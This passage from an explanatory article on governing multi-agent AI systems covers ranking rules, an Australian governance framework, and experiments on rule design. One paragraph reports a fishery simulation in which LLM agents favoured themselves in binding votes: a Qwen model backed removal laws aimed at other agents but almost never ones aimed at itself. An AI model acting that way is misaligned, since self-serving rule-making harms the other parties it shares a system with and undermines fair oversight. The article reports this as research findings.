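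Changing the rules can sometimes make learning agents settle on stable behavior without payments. *Towards Socially-Beneficial Multi-Agent Systems* (Madmon, 2026) describes search and recommendation systems in which creators revise their content to rank higher. If the system always shows the most relevant item, creators may keep revising indefinitely. A different ranking rule guarantees that they eventually stop, as long as each revision improves the result for the creator who makes it.

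### The Australian framework

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute prepared their August 2026 framework for the Australian government. It is an analytical guide and makes no policy recommendations. They sort systems by the least governance that any two interacting agents share, because this determines who can change the rules.

| Setting | Who can change the rules | Examples of controls |
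|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | That organisation | Permissions, tests of the whole system |
| Several organisations share an agreement | Each organisation for its own agents; the members or a platform for the shared rules | Quotas, joint tests, shared logs, delays before deals become final |
| Agents meet in the open, with no common authority | Each organisation for its own agents; everything else needs voluntary standards or public infrastructure | Treating other agents as untrusted, narrow permissions, identity checks |

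A company can misjudge the setting its agent will work in. It may build a customer-service agent to talk to people, but that agent joins a wider system as soon as a customer sends an agent instead. Even if the two agents share a message format, they may misunderstand each other. In one example, a buyer's agent orders 18 bags of coffee for 7 March, and the supplier's agent reads the same record as 18 crates for 3 July.

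The framework is most useful for showing where a company's own controls stop working. A company that limits its agents' use of a shared resource may leave more for competitors, so the limit has to apply to everyone who uses the resource. In open settings, Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted issuer of agent identities and no body able to stop a failure that spreads across platforms. Their list of controls draws on existing research, but they did not test whether the controls work together.

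### Objections and replies

Those who design the rules have their own interests, and a marketplace may favour its own products or fees. Madmon and Tennenholtz also discuss the objection that markets may correct themselves and that intervention can do harm. They reply that mediators should intervene only where there is evidence of a failure, and should explain their reasons. Published rules and logs that nobody can secretly alter help outsiders detect favouritism. But users still can't switch if there is no other marketplace, so a dominant platform also needs outside oversight.

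**Agents may write rules that favour themselves.** In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents wrote and voted on binding laws for a simulated fishery. When there were enough fish, the share of runs in which the group lasted without any agent running out rose from 52.5% to 75%, but the increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests. When the fishery could not support all five, the share rose only from 0% to 2.5%. Agents often proposed removing a member but rarely passed such laws. One Qwen model supported its own proposals 85% of the time when the preview named another agent for removal, and 3% when it named the model itself.

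Agents can still help write ordinary rules, such as catch limits, while people decide who bears a loss. Resources also matter. When Rehm gave the group a reserve at the start, 27.5% of runs succeeded under scarcity, and nearly all of these kept all five agents. The wording of a ballot can sway the vote, so a vote by agents is weak evidence that a rule is fair. The same removal law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent it would remove, and 55% when the removal would happen later and the preview showed no effects.

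**Rules that work well under one set of conditions may fail when those conditions change.** In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) used an automated search to find rules for a game in which agents pay into a shared pool. The resulting rules required agents to contribute everything and punished those who did not. When the pool multiplied contributions by 1.5, these rules scored best, at 0.47, compared with 0.38 for rules the agents wrote themselves. When the pool shrank contributions to 0.75 of their value, the same rules forced agents to waste money and scored worst, at 0.48, compared with 0.54 for the agents' own rules and 0.51 for no rules.

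Niranjani and colleagues suggest starting with rules found by a search and letting agents amend them. Agents may need outside help with enforcement, since those in the experiment never proposed punishment in 30 runs. The experiment changed the incentives but not the model, so it does not show what happens when the agents improve. The selection results from Tewolde and colleagues suggest that some rules work better with more capable agents, but a designer should still set a review date and retest the rules whenever the agents or payoffs change.

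**An efficient rule may divide the gains unfairly.** Banning the price tool raised the total payoff from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second party's payoff fell from 3.90 to 3.85. Madmon and Tennenholtz reply that designers can require that no party end up worse off. In this case, a fixed payment of 0.10 from the first party to the second would leave both better off than before the ban. In the message-format example, the promised payment gives the companies 5 and 3. If a mediator instead tosses a coin to choose one format and recommends it to both, each gets 4 on average, and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation. Designers should also count outsiders' payoffs, because a rule that is fair to the parties may help a cartel share its profits.

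### Retrain the agents or change the rules?

An operator can choose by answering four questions.

1. **Would better agents have avoided the harm under the same rules?** If so, retraining may be enough. More far-sighted agents could have preserved the energy reserve, for example.
2. **Who controls the agents?** A company can retrain its own agents but not its competitors'. If the harm depends on both, it needs a shared rule.
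3. **Can anyone detect violations and enforce the rule?** If not, the company should limit what its own agent can do, or keep it out of that setting.
4. **Who would lose from the change?** The answer should include people outside the group, and any compensation should be part of the rule.

If the operator can change both the rules and the agent, it should test each change alone and then both together, because a rule can hide a weakness in an agent that reappears in other settings. It should also check what happens if the other side does not change. In the prisoner's dilemma, whether the other side changes makes a large difference to player A.

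| Change | B cooperates or delegates too | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| Train A always to cooperate | −1 | −3 |
| Offer both a mediator, and A delegates | −1 | −2 |

If one company owns both agents, it can train both to cooperate without a mediator. If it owns only A, the mediator is safer, because A does no worse than before if B refuses it. If there is no trustworthy mediator but the agents will meet repeatedly, the company can train A to reciprocate, which limits most of the loss to the first round if B keeps defecting.
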